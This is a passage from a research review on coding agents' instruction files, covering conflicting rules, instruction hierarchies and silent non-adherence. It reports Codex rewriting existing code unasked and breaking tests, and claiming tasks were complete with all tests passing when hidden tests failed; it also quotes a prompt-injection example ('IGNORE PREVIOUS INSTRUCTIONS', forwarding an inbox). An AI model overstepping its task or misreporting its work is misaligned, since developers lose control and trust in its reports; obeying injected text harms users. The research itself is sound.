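The third prediction was that at least a fifth of conflicts would involve text outside the file. Nobody has counted conflicts within and between files in the same projects, but a rough estimate is possible. Of 100 projects with instruction files, about a third have several formats, and two files in the same project share perhaps eight topics, which makes about 260 pairs of sections. If 16.1 percent of the pairs diverge and half of those share a scope, there are about 20 conflicts between files, compared with 16 files in 100 that contradict themselves. The prediction probably holds, even without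 counting conflicts with system prompts. However, in many of the conflicts between files, as in Dawarich, the two files never reach the same model.

### Checking a prompt pair by pair

A long prompt could be checked much like a firewall if someone first labelled what each part covers and requires. Mason (2026), in *Arbiter*, did this for the system prompt of Claude Code version 2.1.50, which was 1,490 lines long. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and gave each block four labels:

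- its tier, such as system or application;
- its category, such as security or workflow;
- its force, which could be a mandate, a prohibition, guidance or information;
- its scope, meaning the tools or topics it covers.

Five rules then check pairs of blocks for a mandate that conflicts with a prohibition, the same constraint in different words, word-for-word repetition, unclear priority, or a hidden dependency between the two. An ordinary program can apply the rules for word-for-word repetition and priority, but the other three need a language model for at least part of the work.

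The number of pairs grows quickly. A prompt with *n* blocks has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 56 blocks make 1,540 pairs, and checking each pair against five rules takes 7,700 checks. Mason's figure of about 15,680 counts each pair in both orders and also compares each block with itself. Arbiter skips pairs whose labels rule out a problem, such as two blocks about unrelated tools, which leaves 100 to 200 pairs. The seven instructions in the orders service's original file make only 21 pairs.

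Comparing instructions in pairs misses conflicts that arise only when three are combined. An agent may be able to follow any two of "commit after every change", "run all the tests before every commit" and "finish within ten minutes", but it can't follow all three if the tests take four minutes and the task needs three changes. Checking every group of three among 56 blocks would require 27,720 comparisons.

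Mason found 21 problems in the Claude Code prompt. Four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite, a tool the agent uses to list its tasks. The general instructions told the agent to always use it, but the instructions for commits and pull requests told it never to. Another 13 were overlaps, such as a rule about reading a file before editing it that appeared in three places with slightly different wording. The other four were two unclear priorities and two hidden dependencies. In one dependency, planning mode restricted the tools for editing files while a general rule forbade using the command line instead, and there was no mention in the prompt that the two rules together blocked both ways of editing files.

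The TodoWrite contradictions may be less serious than Mason's "critical" label suggests. If a model assumes that specific instructions override general ones, "never use TodoWrite" during a commit is an exception. A firewall administrator who wrote such an exception above the general rule would get only a warning. But the prompt did not state that specific instructions take precedence, so the outcome depended on the model's judgement.

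According to Mason, a program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. The program would first need correctly labelled blocks, and deciding what a paragraph covers is the hard part. Mason labelled both the blocks and the problems by hand, and no one else checked the labels. The study therefore can't show how many problems the method misses or how many of its warnings would be false.

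In a separate test, Mason gave the prompts of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent) to a series of language models and asked them to note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings for 27 cents, not counting one model that Mason used through a subscription. One finding was that Gemini CLI's prompt required a sentence of explanation before every use of a tool but also asked for fewer than three lines of output. An agent can hardly follow both instructions on a task that needs several tools. Mason kept no record of which findings were correct. Each model had instructions not to repeat earlier findings, and a revised version of the paper withdraws the claim that the models had confirmed one another's results.

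All three vendors' prompts told the agent to persist until the task was finished and also to ask before acting when something was unclear. They also named several sources of authority without fully explaining which took precedence. Operators can't remove these tensions by editing their own instruction files, but they can avoid adding to them. The vendors' prompts also keep changing, and by version 2.1.71 Claude Code's prompt already had a different structure.

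### Models notice conflicts but seldom mention them

Many conflicts would do little harm if agents reported them. In *ConInstruct*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested separately whether a model can recognise a conflict and whether it tells the user. They wrote 100 requests for tasks such as emails, stories and travel plans, added detailed requirements to each, and then appended others that contradicted them. One email had to contain exactly five sentences and also at least ten.

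When the researchers asked the models directly whether a request contained a conflict, the better models usually answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 87.3 percent on F1, a measure that falls when a model misses conflicts or raises false alarms. Random guessing would score about 49 percent.

The models behaved differently when they simply received the request. With one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without mentioning them in 97.5 percent of cases. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best, but it alerted the user in only 45 percent of cases, asking what the user wanted in 36 percent and choosing a solution and explaining it in 9 percent. Some models mentioned conflicts more often when there were more of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 32 percent of cases with one or two conflicts and 64 percent with five or six.

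He and colleagues also added a prompt that told the models to look for conflicts and ask about them. The table gives the results for requests with one conflict and for requests with none:

| Model | Asked about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asked about a real conflict, with the prompt | False alarms with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 96% | 53% |
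| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 84% | 22% |

A line such as "tell me if any instructions conflict" may help, but it could also lead to needless questions. Most pairs of lines in an instruction file don't conflict, so even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 4 of 1,540 pairs conflict, and a checker finds all 4 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It will raise about 15 false alarms, and only about a fifth of its warnings will be correct.

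All of these models are old, and the tasks involved writing rather than code. Each conflict was within a single user message, where it is easier to notice than a conflict between a company's instruction file and a subfolder's. Newer agents may report more conflicts. The experiment still shows that an agent not reporting a conflict is poor evidence that its instructions are consistent.

When the models did not mention a conflict, they were more likely to follow the requirement that came later. This is only a tendency, and He and colleagues measured it for three of their nine types of conflict, so a team shouldn't rely on it to give the last file priority.

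### Can a ranking settle the matter?

One remedy for conflicting instructions is to tell the model which ones take priority. The instruction hierarchy does this only for a few roles, so it doesn't rank a company's, a developer's and a project's instruction files when they all arrive in the same role.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can follow a finer ranking. Its benchmark has 853 tasks and up to 12 levels of priority. Each ranked instruction carries a number, and a sentence at the start explains that the lower number takes priority. In a typical programming task, the model receives 12 instructions about code style, such as indentation and quotation marks. These contain about ten conflicts, and resolving them leaves six instructions in force. The model passes only if it obeys all six and its code works.

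The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7 percent of all tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 33.2 percent. The models handle individual conflicts correctly more often than they pass whole tasks. A model that got each of six instructions right 87 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 43 percent of tasks (0.87 to the power of 6).

Zhang and colleagues kept the number of instructions in force constant and raised the number of priority levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Every model's accuracy fell, by between 6.8 and 24.1 percentage points, so the difficulty evidently came from resolving the conflicts as well as from following the instructions that remained. Increasing GPT-5.4's reasoning raised its score on programming tasks from 15.5 percent with no reasoning to 60.9 percent at the high setting.

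How the researchers wrote the ranking also affected the results. When they switched to a format in which the higher number won, accuracy on programming tasks fell by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, though some other models improved. In another test, changing the numbers slightly while keeping their order changed the result of at least 8 percent of tasks for five of six models. Some of those results might have changed even if the researchers had just rerun the identical prompt.

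Few instruction files contain ten conflicts about code style, so the benchmark is harder than ordinary work in that respect. But it also explicitly ranks every competing instruction, which ordinary files don't. Later models may handle such rankings better. For a team with two conflicting indentation rules, deleting one is still simpler and more reliable than explaining which takes precedence.

### Two sensible rules that clash on some tasks

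Some conflicts appear only on particular tasks. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, found one by accident. Dhuri gave four coding agents a 278-word file of rules for small web services and programming tasks in three steps. Each task had tests written in advance that the agents could not read.

One rule said the program had to require an idempotency key with any request that a customer's software might send twice, for instance after a lost connection. The key would let the program recognise a repeat and avoid charging the customer again. The rule gave webhooks (automatic messages between services) and payment calls as examples. Another rule was to implement exactly what each task asked. The tasks did not ask for such keys, and the hidden tests never sent one.

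Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (an open-source agent, here with a DeepSeek model) followed the task, and their average scores on the hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points from runs without the file. Codex followed the rule about keys instead, and its score fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. It lost points in six of its 12 repositories, and in all six its messages mentioned the added requirement. Codex passed every test with a neutral file of about the same length, so the file's length does not explain the drop.

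In 11 of its 36 steps with the rules, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but fewer than half of the hidden tests passed. Its own tests had passed, because they included the key. The 11 steps came from only four repositories, where the later steps inherited the problem from the first. Each agent had just one scored run per repository and version of the file, so the study can't show how often Codex would make the same choice again.

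Codex's reading was defensible. The file's instruction to choose "the strictest reading consistent with the task" when a requirement was ambiguous could favour adding the key, but its later instruction, "Do not invent scope", favours leaving it out. Dhuri acknowledges that the hidden tests reflect one interpretation of the file. In a live shop, requiring a key that existing customers' software doesn't send would block their orders, but omitting it could lead to double charges. The developer has to decide which risk matters more, and could state the decision in a line such as "Add idempotency keys to new payment routes; elsewhere, only if the task asks for them."

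A checker that compares rules in pairs would struggle to find this conflict in advance. "Implement exactly what each task asks" could conflict with every other rule in the file, because some task could omit whatever the other rule requires. Flagging all those pairs would make the one that mattered hard to find, and the checker couldn't narrow them down because the file doesn't show which tasks the developers will assign.

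## What agents do when an instruction contradicts the code

An instruction can also conflict with the code. For example, the instruction file for the orders service might contain the line "Store prices as floating-point numbers", while every module stores them as whole cents. The choice affects totals because floating-point numbers represent most decimal fractions only approximately. A program that adds 0.1 ten times gets 0.9999999999999999, and a long bill can end up a cent off. An agent asked to add a discount feature reads both the instruction and the existing code, but its new code can match only one of them. In experiments, agents nearly always follow the instruction.

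### Why models rank the text they read

One explanation starts with the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of instructions that vendors train their models to follow. OpenAI introduced it as a defence against attacks. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes one such attack, called prompt injection, in which an email assistant opens a message containing the words "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS" and an order to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that gives all text the same standing may obey. The paper compares such a model to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges.

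One proposed remedy for conflicting instructions is to rank text by its source. System messages come first, then the user's messages, then the model's earlier output, and finally the output of tools, such as search results. The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher ones. For example, if the system message sets up a car salesman bot and the user asks for answers in Spanish, the bot should switch to Spanish. If the user orders it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the order or refuse.

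Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this hierarchy using two kinds of examples. In the first, they split a compatible set of instructions, such as a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across the ranks and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction the model found while browsing as a conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) introduced a newer training set for the same purpose. Training GPT-5-Mini on it raised the model's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1 to 94.1 percent.

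OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives tool output no authority by default. It makes an exception for programming, because a user who asks for a feature implicitly wants the agent to follow AGENTS and README files and relevant code comments, even if the agent finds them through a tool. In Claude Code and Codex, the project's main instruction file doesn't need the exception, because the harness delivers it in a user message. The agent receives code as tool output when it later opens a file, so the instruction file has more authority than the code.

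### Forty projects with outdated instruction files

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects to measure what agents do when instructions contradict the code. Each project had three to eight working modules, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The code followed one set of conventions throughout, and the instruction file prescribed another. To add the feature, an agent had to choose between the two four or five times, for example when deciding whether to report progress with `print` or through a logging library.

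There were 16 kinds of choice, each tested in both directions. For example, the file called for `print` and the code used logging in some projects, and the reverse was true in others, so a model's general preference for logging couldn't consistently favour the file or the code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each worked on every project four times, twice with an extra sentence in the developer's personal instruction file and twice without it, for a total of 320 runs. The request described only what the feature should do.

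Without the extra sentence, 649 of 720 choices (90.1 percent) followed the outdated file and 4.2 percent followed the code. The rest matched neither. Claude Code followed the file in 86.4 percent of its choices and Codex in 93.9 percent. Both agents usually followed the file in every kind of case except money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time.

Xu and Wu illustrate the sequence of events with a conflict over status messages. Before the task starts, Claude Code's harness gives the model the text of CLAUDE.md, which includes the line "Report warnings and status messages with print()." A notice before the text says that the model "MUST follow" the instructions "exactly as written". The agent then receives the feature request and opens `inventory.py`, where a call to `logger.info` records each delivery. With both the instruction and the contradicting code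 in its context, the model writes the new code with `print` and mentions in its final reply that the existing code uses logging.

Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs, but 86.2 percent of its choices in those runs still followed the instruction file. In one reply it listed four modules whose conventions "go against CLAUDE.md", so it had evidently concluded that the code was at fault.

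Codex mentioned the conflict in only 2 of 80 runs. In 60 runs it followed AGENTS.md without comment, and in the other 20 it also rewrote existing code to match, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. In a project called kanbanlite, the code defined the columns of a task board as an enumeration, a fixed list of named values. AGENTS.md called for plain text constants, so Codex replaced the enumeration, and the original tests could no longer import it.

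The original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Xu and Wu restored the test files before running them. This matters because an agent that changes how a module works may also change the tests to match. The developer would then see every test pass, while other programs that rely on the module's old behavior would stop working.

The fourth prediction was that an agent would tell the user about a wrong instruction in fewer than one run in six. This was true of Codex but clearly false of Claude Code, so the comparison with database servers fails for at least one widely used agent. However, Claude Code gave its warning after writing the code, and the warning helps only a developer who reads the final reply. The runs were unattended, so they don't show whether either agent would have asked a question if someone had been there to answer.

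### The effect of one sentence

The extra sentence covers cases where documentation and code disagree. It tells the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply. The results changed almost completely:

| | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
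| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 63 of 80 | 80 of 80 |

For both agents together, the sentence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. Runs with the sentence also took slightly less time. The sentence probably worked because it deals with exactly this kind of disagreement. Its position doesn't explain the effect, because both harnesses place the personal file, which contained the sentence, before the project's file, which contained the contrary line.

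The sentence contains two requests, and Xu and Wu did not test them separately. The request to report inconsistencies can't explain the change in Claude Code, which already reported nearly all of them while following the file. It may have mattered for Codex, because an agent that has to list inconsistencies must first look for them.

### An earlier experiment with a written standard

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) had already found the same tendency. The test project's STYLE.md stated ten rules, and the existing code broke either four or all ten of them. A script gave the agent one task at a time so that it couldn't read ahead, and each task required different logic so that one template couldn't solve them all. In all 39 trials, across three models in one harness and a second harness, the agents followed STYLE.md on every rule the existing code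 broke.

In some trials the document prescribed good practice and the code showed poor practice, so the agents could have been following their own judgement rather than the document. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also ran trials in which the document prescribed poor practice and the code showed good practice. The agents followed the document, writing amounts of money as floating-point numbers although the surrounding code used whole cents, and recording times without a time zone. They never changed the existing code to remove the contradiction, although Codex later did so in Xu and Wu's projects.

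Claude Code handled money differently in the later study, perhaps because the newer model tends to use whole cents regardless of the instruction file. That would be a useful safeguard, but it wouldn't help where both conventions are reasonable.

Mohammadi and colleagues also measured what a wrong standard costs compared with none. They scored 3,385 decisions from 30 trials by whether the agent chose the better practice:

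| What the agent had besides its task | Better practice chosen |
|---|---|
| Code that showed the better practice, and a standard that agreed | 100% |
| The same code and no standard | 33% |
| The same code and a standard that prescribed the worse practice | 0% |

They conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than leaving it in place. This is convincing for a single wrong line, but a real instruction file usually also contains correct lines, and deleting the whole file would lose those too. Deletion is also only a partial repair. In the middle row, all the relevant code showed the better practice, yet the agents departed from it in two-thirds of their decisions. Correcting the line would probably have prevented nearly all of these departures.

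### When following the file is right

Teams often write a rule because they want new code to differ from the old. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such rules. Their main test codebase was a small web service with six endpoints (addresses at which a program accepts requests), three for tasks and three for projects. The agent had to add another endpoint for tasks. Hidden tests accepted either of two designs, such as a task's identifier as the number 1 or the text "1".

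In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, all six existing endpoints used the opposite of the design the researchers wanted. With no guidance, none of 60 runs produced the desired design. The researchers then added a written rule to the task, such as "Serialize task identifiers as strings in the new endpoint", and stated that it took precedence over the existing code. In 59 of 60 runs, the agents followed the rule and passed the tests. A code example without such a statement worked in only 38 of 60 runs.

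The rule worked as well in the instruction file as in the task. In a separate comparison, agents succeeded in all 60 runs with the rule in the task and in all 60 with it in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. In four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript, a rule about response format in the instruction file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

Without a specific rule, the agents mostly copied nearby code. They used a particular design for the new task endpoint in 96 percent of runs when all three existing task endpoints used it, but in only 4 percent when just the three project endpoints did. The task description in these runs included an instruction to follow existing conventions. Mohammadi and colleagues may have found that code had less influence because their agents had less reason to copy it.

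Codex with GPT-6 Sol behaved much the same way in both October studies, but the studies scored it differently because they made different assumptions about what the team wanted. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, it followed the instruction file in all 90 runs where the file had a rule that contradicted the existing code, which counted as success. In Xu and Wu's experiment, it did so in 93.9 percent of its choices, which counted as failure.

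Suppose the orders service's instruction file contains "Return order numbers as text", but all the code returns them as numbers. The team may have switched from text to numbers last year and forgotten to update the line. An agent that follows it will break the software of customers who now expect numbers. But the team may instead be moving to text, because a web browser can garble a number with more than 15 digits. An agent that copies the existing code then adds to the work the team is trying to finish. Both cases have the same line and the same code, so neither always following the file nor always following the code is right in both.

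### Would the sentence spoil a migration?

Neither study tested Xu and Wu's sentence on a project in the middle of such a migration, but Xu and Wu's results give a good idea of what would happen. Every kind of choice appeared in both directions, so some of their projects had code that used `print` and an instruction file that called for logging. A team that had just decided to move from `print` to logging would have the same code and the same instruction. With the sentence, agents followed the existing code in 91.4 percent of choices, so they would probably write most of the team's new code in the old style. They would at least report the inconsistency, and the team could then correct the instructions.

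Despite the sentence, the model might still follow a rule explicitly written to take precedence over existing code, like those in Zhu and colleagues' study. It would then have two instructions of the same rank, each written to take priority, and nobody has measured which it would follow. Putting the migration rule in the task is probably safer, because the sentence applies only to documentation.

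Whether telling agents to follow the code over the file does more good than harm depends on why the two disagree. If 70 percent of the conflicts in a project come from outdated lines in the file and 30 percent from migrations, following the code is wrong in 30 percent of cases and following the file is wrong in 70 percent. If the proportions are reversed, following the file is the better choice. For conventions such as logging, nobody has counted how often each cause occurs. Nearly all the broken dependency rules that Ghimire and Damian found had been broken from the start. Many of these rules may have been goals, and an instruction to follow the code would direct agents to ignore them.

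Xu and Wu also suggest that makers of agent software put the rule in the system prompt, so that users get it automatically. It would then also apply to teams in the middle of a migration and take precedence over their own instruction file. The rule seems better suited to a personal or project file, where someone who knows the project can remove it.

A better rule would have to take account of how the conflict arose. The project's history offers some signs:

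| What happened | What the history shows | What new code should follow |
|---|---|---|
| The team changed the code and forgot the line | The code matched the line once, and all of it has since changed | The code |
| The team has decided to migrate | The line is newer than the code that breaks it | The file |
| Someone broke a rule that the team still wants | Older code follows the line, and some newer code doesn't | The file |
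| The line came from a template and was never true | No version of the code ever matched the line | Usually the code |

These signs are not sufficient. An instruction copied from a template looks the same as one written on the first day of a migration, and code that breaks a rule by accident looks the same as a half-finished move away from that rule. In both cases, only someone on the team can say which it is.

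The simplest solution is for the team to mark which rules are migrations, since there are usually few and the people running them know them well. The instruction could be: "Follow rules marked as migrations in new code. If any other rule contradicts all the code around your change, follow the code and report the rule. Don't rewrite existing code unless the task requires it." Nobody has tested this wording. Its last sentence addresses the most harmful behaviour in Xu and Wu's runs, and is right whether the rule or the code is out of date.

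OpenAI's guidelines allow such judgement. Under them, an instruction "suspected to be mistaken" does not apply, and a model should keep the side effects of its work small. When a model is unsure about instructions it found through a tool, it should ask about them if a wrong guess could do serious damage. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and point it out in the final answer. Codex's unannounced rewrites fell far short of this guidance. Getting a model to suspect that a clear, reasonable instruction is wrong may be a bigger difficulty than the principles themselves.

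### How far the hierarchy explains the behaviour

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, in which the outdated line has the priority of an instruction and the code has the lower priority of tool output. They predicted that agents would follow the instruction file even after noticing the conflict, and that an instruction to prefer the code would reverse this. Both predictions were correct. Claude Code's emphatic notice about following instructions exactly can't be necessary for this behaviour, because Codex has no such notice and followed the file even more often.

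The experiment shows that these agents can follow the code and will do so if an instruction tells them to. It doesn't show that they otherwise follow the file because they were trained on the hierarchy. A simpler explanation that fits the same results is that they do as they are told, without ranking sources. A model trained only to do that would use `print`, because "Report status messages with print()" is a request and a call to `logger.info` is not, and it would also obey the added sentence.

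Other evidence suggests that rank is not the whole explanation. Claude Code and Codex do not automatically load a file named STYLE.md, so Mohammadi and colleagues' agents presumably opened it with a tool, as they did the code. They still followed it in every trial, so their preference apparently did not depend on the two texts arriving in different ways, though the tasks may have raised the file's standing by telling the agents to read it. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the agents followed the document because of its authority, because it was prose rather than code, or because of the order in which they read the two.

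Zhu and colleagues' results show that an instruction's form matters even when its rank is the same. They put both the rules and the code examples in the task description. When the aim was to return identifiers as text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all 15 runs with the rule and in none of the 15 with the example. Clearly stating what should take precedence evidently has an effect beyond that of where the statement appears in the conversation.

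Agents don't follow every outdated instruction. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, they never used the outdated code locations. An agent that looks for code in the wrong place soon finds that it isn't there, but nothing visibly goes wrong when it uses `print` in a project that uses logging.

The published training methods don't settle what an agent will do when an instruction contradicts the code. Wallace and colleagues trained their model to disregard commands that an attacker had hidden in search results. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes several later training sets that are also built around conflicting instructions. A model trained on such examples might learn to give less weight to everything that comes from a tool, or it might learn only to disregard commands there. Existing code can show a convention without commanding the model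 to follow it. The vendors also haven't published the full training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol.

Two experiments would help. Researchers could give an agent the same outdated line either in a user message or in a file it opens itself. They could also run one model on Xu and Wu's projects before and after training it on the hierarchy, which is feasible because Guo and colleagues have released their training set. If that training makes agents follow outdated lines more often, stronger protection against prompt injection will create a problem for every team with an old instruction file. If it makes no difference, vendors could teach their models to check a line against the code without weakening that protection.

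## Instructions that are ignored without any error

Agents sometimes skip an instruction, and usually nothing alerts the developer. Ordinary software can hide configuration mistakes too, and researchers have studied this by inserting wrong settings on purpose. Zhang and Ernst (2015) did this with four mature Java programs in *Proactive Detection of Inadequate Diagnostic Messages for Software Configuration Errors*. Their tool changed one setting at a time in a working configuration, by deleting the value, misspelling it, changing its capitals or substituting a random one. It then ran the program's tests and collected the messages from those that failed. A message counted as adequate if it named the setting or its value, or resembled the manual's description of the setting.

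Of 50 distinct cases, 7 produced an adequate message, 18 an ambiguous one and 25 none. When a setting for its error log had a wrong value, the database Derby reported "Unable to establish connection", which would lead most people to check the network. When given an output format that doesn't exist, JMeter, a program for testing how much traffic a website can take, saved its results as XML without any message. Developers of the four programs confirmed 30 of the 43 inadequate responses that Zhang and Ernst reported. The tool could detect a problem only when a test failed, and each program had between 5 and 16 tests, so it probably missed other silent changes.

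### Settings that fail only when they are needed

A wrong setting can also have no effect for months. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, call this a latent configuration error. The program starts normally because it doesn't use the setting until a special task or an emergency. At one large storage company, latent errors made up 47.6 percent of customers' configuration problems but 75 percent of the most severe ones, and they took about 31 percent longer to diagnose on average. Latent errors are more often severe partly because the least-used settings tend to control things like backup and recovery.

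One configuration of the web program Squid named a helper program that did not exist. Squid needed the helper only when it started a new log file, which first happened after days of normal running. The server then hung for more than seven hours, and the diagnosis took 48 hours. In HDFS, Hadoop's file system, a standby server takes over if the main one fails. A mistyped number in the takeover settings has no effect until the main server fails. The takeover then fails too, and nobody can reach any of the files.

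Xu and colleagues examined 182 settings for reliability and recovery in six widely used programs. For 37 of these settings (20.3 percent), a mistake could get past startup unnoticed. The team built a tool, PCheck, that finds the code in which a program uses each setting and runs a harmless version of it at startup. For instance, if the program will later need to open a file, PCheck tests at startup whether it can. The tool detected more than 75 percent of 58 latent errors.

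PCheck works because a program's code determines exactly what it will do with a setting, but an instruction file has no such code. Suppose the orders service's file contains the line "If a release fails, run `make rollback`", and the project has no `rollback` command. This causes no problem until a release fails. Someone could discover that the command is missing by searching the project beforehand. But even if the command exists, a search can't show whether the agent will follow the instruction when a release fails.

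### Why a skipped instruction is hard to notice

A harness only copies the instruction file into the context, and nothing records afterwards which lines the model used. McMillan (2026) writes in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* that such a file has "no built-in confirmation that its rules have been followed". A database, by contrast, has to recognise each line of its settings file before it can use that line.

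The agent's work often doesn't show that an instruction was ignored, either. If the agent indents a new file in `src/db/` with two spaces despite an instruction not to, a reviewer may find this reasonable because the older files there do the same. The result looks the same whether the harness didn't load the instruction file, the model overlooked the instruction, or the model decided it didn't apply.

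Agents mostly break instructions by leaving something out. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks with 25 to 35 rules each and judged every applicable rule separately. Adherence ranged from 72.1 to 85.9 percent across models. In 77.1 percent of the 8,440 failures, the agent had done too little, for example by skipping a required step, mainly because most rules demand an action. The models failed such rules 23.8 percent of the time, only slightly more often than prohibitions and upper limits (20.8 percent). But a reviewer can often see a forbidden action in the finished code, and can't see there that the agent never ran a required check.

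An instruction can also appear to work when the agent ignores it. A developer who writes "Use descriptive variable names" will probably get descriptive names with or without the line. Huang and colleagues identified default behavior by running tasks on nine models without the rule in question, and used earlier labels where those runs were inconclusive. All 12 models in the main test did worse on rules that went against the defaults, scoring on average 5.8 points below their score for all rules. These rules made up about half of the verdicts, so models scored roughly 12 points lower on them than on the remaining rules. A team can therefore find out whether an agent uses its instruction file by watching a rule that the agent would not follow by itself.

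### An experiment with one easily checked rule

McMillan's experiment used a rule of this sort. The instruction file required Claude Code to begin the body of every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`, supposedly for an internal audit system. In sessions without the file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so the instruction caused it wherever it appeared. After each session, a program checked whether the body of each function the agent had written or changed began with exactly that comment. The study covered 16,050 functions from 1,650 sessions, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is now an old model.

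McMillan varied four features of the files and ran at least 50 sessions with each version:

| Feature | Versions | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2, 63, 128, 187 or 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone; with AGENTS.md; with AGENTS.md and two subfolder files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
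| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these features had a statistically detectable effect, not even a rule in AGENTS.md against ordinary comments inside functions. In a further analysis, the data favoured no effect over some effect by about 10 to 1 for length and 19 to 1 for contradiction. The evidence on position and number of files is weaker.

The design could have missed effects large enough to matter. According to McMillan's simulations, its chance of detecting a 10-point effect was 70 percent for length, 82 percent for the number of files, and 99 percent for position and contradiction. McMillan concludes that position and number of files can't change adherence by more than about 6 points, but this limit is too low. The largest differences were about 6 points, with a margin of error of another 6. Moving the rule from the top of the file to the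 bottom could therefore have lowered adherence by anywhere from 0 to about 12 points. The true range is probably a little wider, because functions from the same session are not independent of one another.

Within these limits, the results don't support the common advice to keep instruction files under 200 lines, at least for adherence. However, they cover only one short, emphatic rule. A long file might reduce adherence more for a rule that needs judgement.

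About a third of the functions lacked the comment, although the rule was very simple. The task affected adherence more than the file did. The comment appeared in 45.1 percent of functions when the agent reorganised an existing sidebar, compared with 71.3 percent when it built a new dashboard. Only one of the five tasks consisted mainly of changing existing code, so the study can't show whether such work generally lowers adherence.

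Adherence also declined within sessions. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds that the comment appeared by 5.6 percent on average. At that rate, an 80 percent chance (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 69 percent ten functions later (4 × 0.944^10, or odds of about 2.2 to 1).

The real decline was less regular than this. It was steep for the dashboard and gentler for the sidebar, and a third task, adding a login system, showed no decline on average. In the 756 sessions where the agent left out the comment at least once, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, but 55 percent of the later functions still had the comment, so the agent had evidently not lost the rule altogether. McMillan noticed the pattern only during the analysis and did not test any explanation for it, though it recurred in a second project and with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer who checks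 only the first few functions could easily overestimate how often the rest follow the rule.

The agent's remarks did not reliably show whether it had followed the rule. It mentioned the rule in only 9.7 percent of the 1,150 main sessions that included one. When it did, 28 percent of the functions still lacked the required comment, and when it didn't, 63 percent had it. In Xu and Wu's runs, Claude Code nearly always reported that the instructions and the code disagreed, but an agent can't report breaking a rule it has overlooked.

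### Does it matter where an instruction is?

In the main Harness-IF test, models followed 83.1 percent of the rules in tool descriptions, 79.1 percent in project files such as CLAUDE.md, 78.6 percent in skill descriptions, 73.6 percent in system prompts and 54.5 percent in the user's request. Each place had different rules, so these figures don't show that tool descriptions are the best place for a rule. Every rule in the user's requests went against the models' defaults, while the other places had a mix of rules that did and rules that didn't.

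A separate, smaller experiment by Huang and colleagues compared how strongly models follow rules in different places. They took four pairs of contradictory style rules, put the two rules of each pair in different places, and swapped them in other runs so that neither place always had the easier rule. Across nine models, 889 runs had a clear winner. Rules in system prompts, project files and user requests tied for first, followed by those in tool descriptions and then skill descriptions. The researchers' estimates of each place's strength imply that a rule in a project file would beat one in a skill description about 87 percent of the time and one in a tool description about 76 percent.

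Placement therefore seems to matter when instructions conflict. If a skill for preparing releases contradicts AGENTS.md, the agent will probably follow AGENTS.md, and the skill's author may never learn why the skill doesn't work. But the ranking is an average, and only six of the nine models reproduced it exactly. All of them are older models, and the test covered only four conflicts about style, so the ranking may not hold for other kinds of rules, such as those about payments.

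The main test's exact adherence figures could change considerably if a different language model judged the results. A model took part in 86.8 percent of the verdicts, and when the researchers replaced it with another, the two agreed on only 62.1 percent of 116 cases. The conflict experiment avoided this problem by using only automatic checks.

### What a whole file does to results

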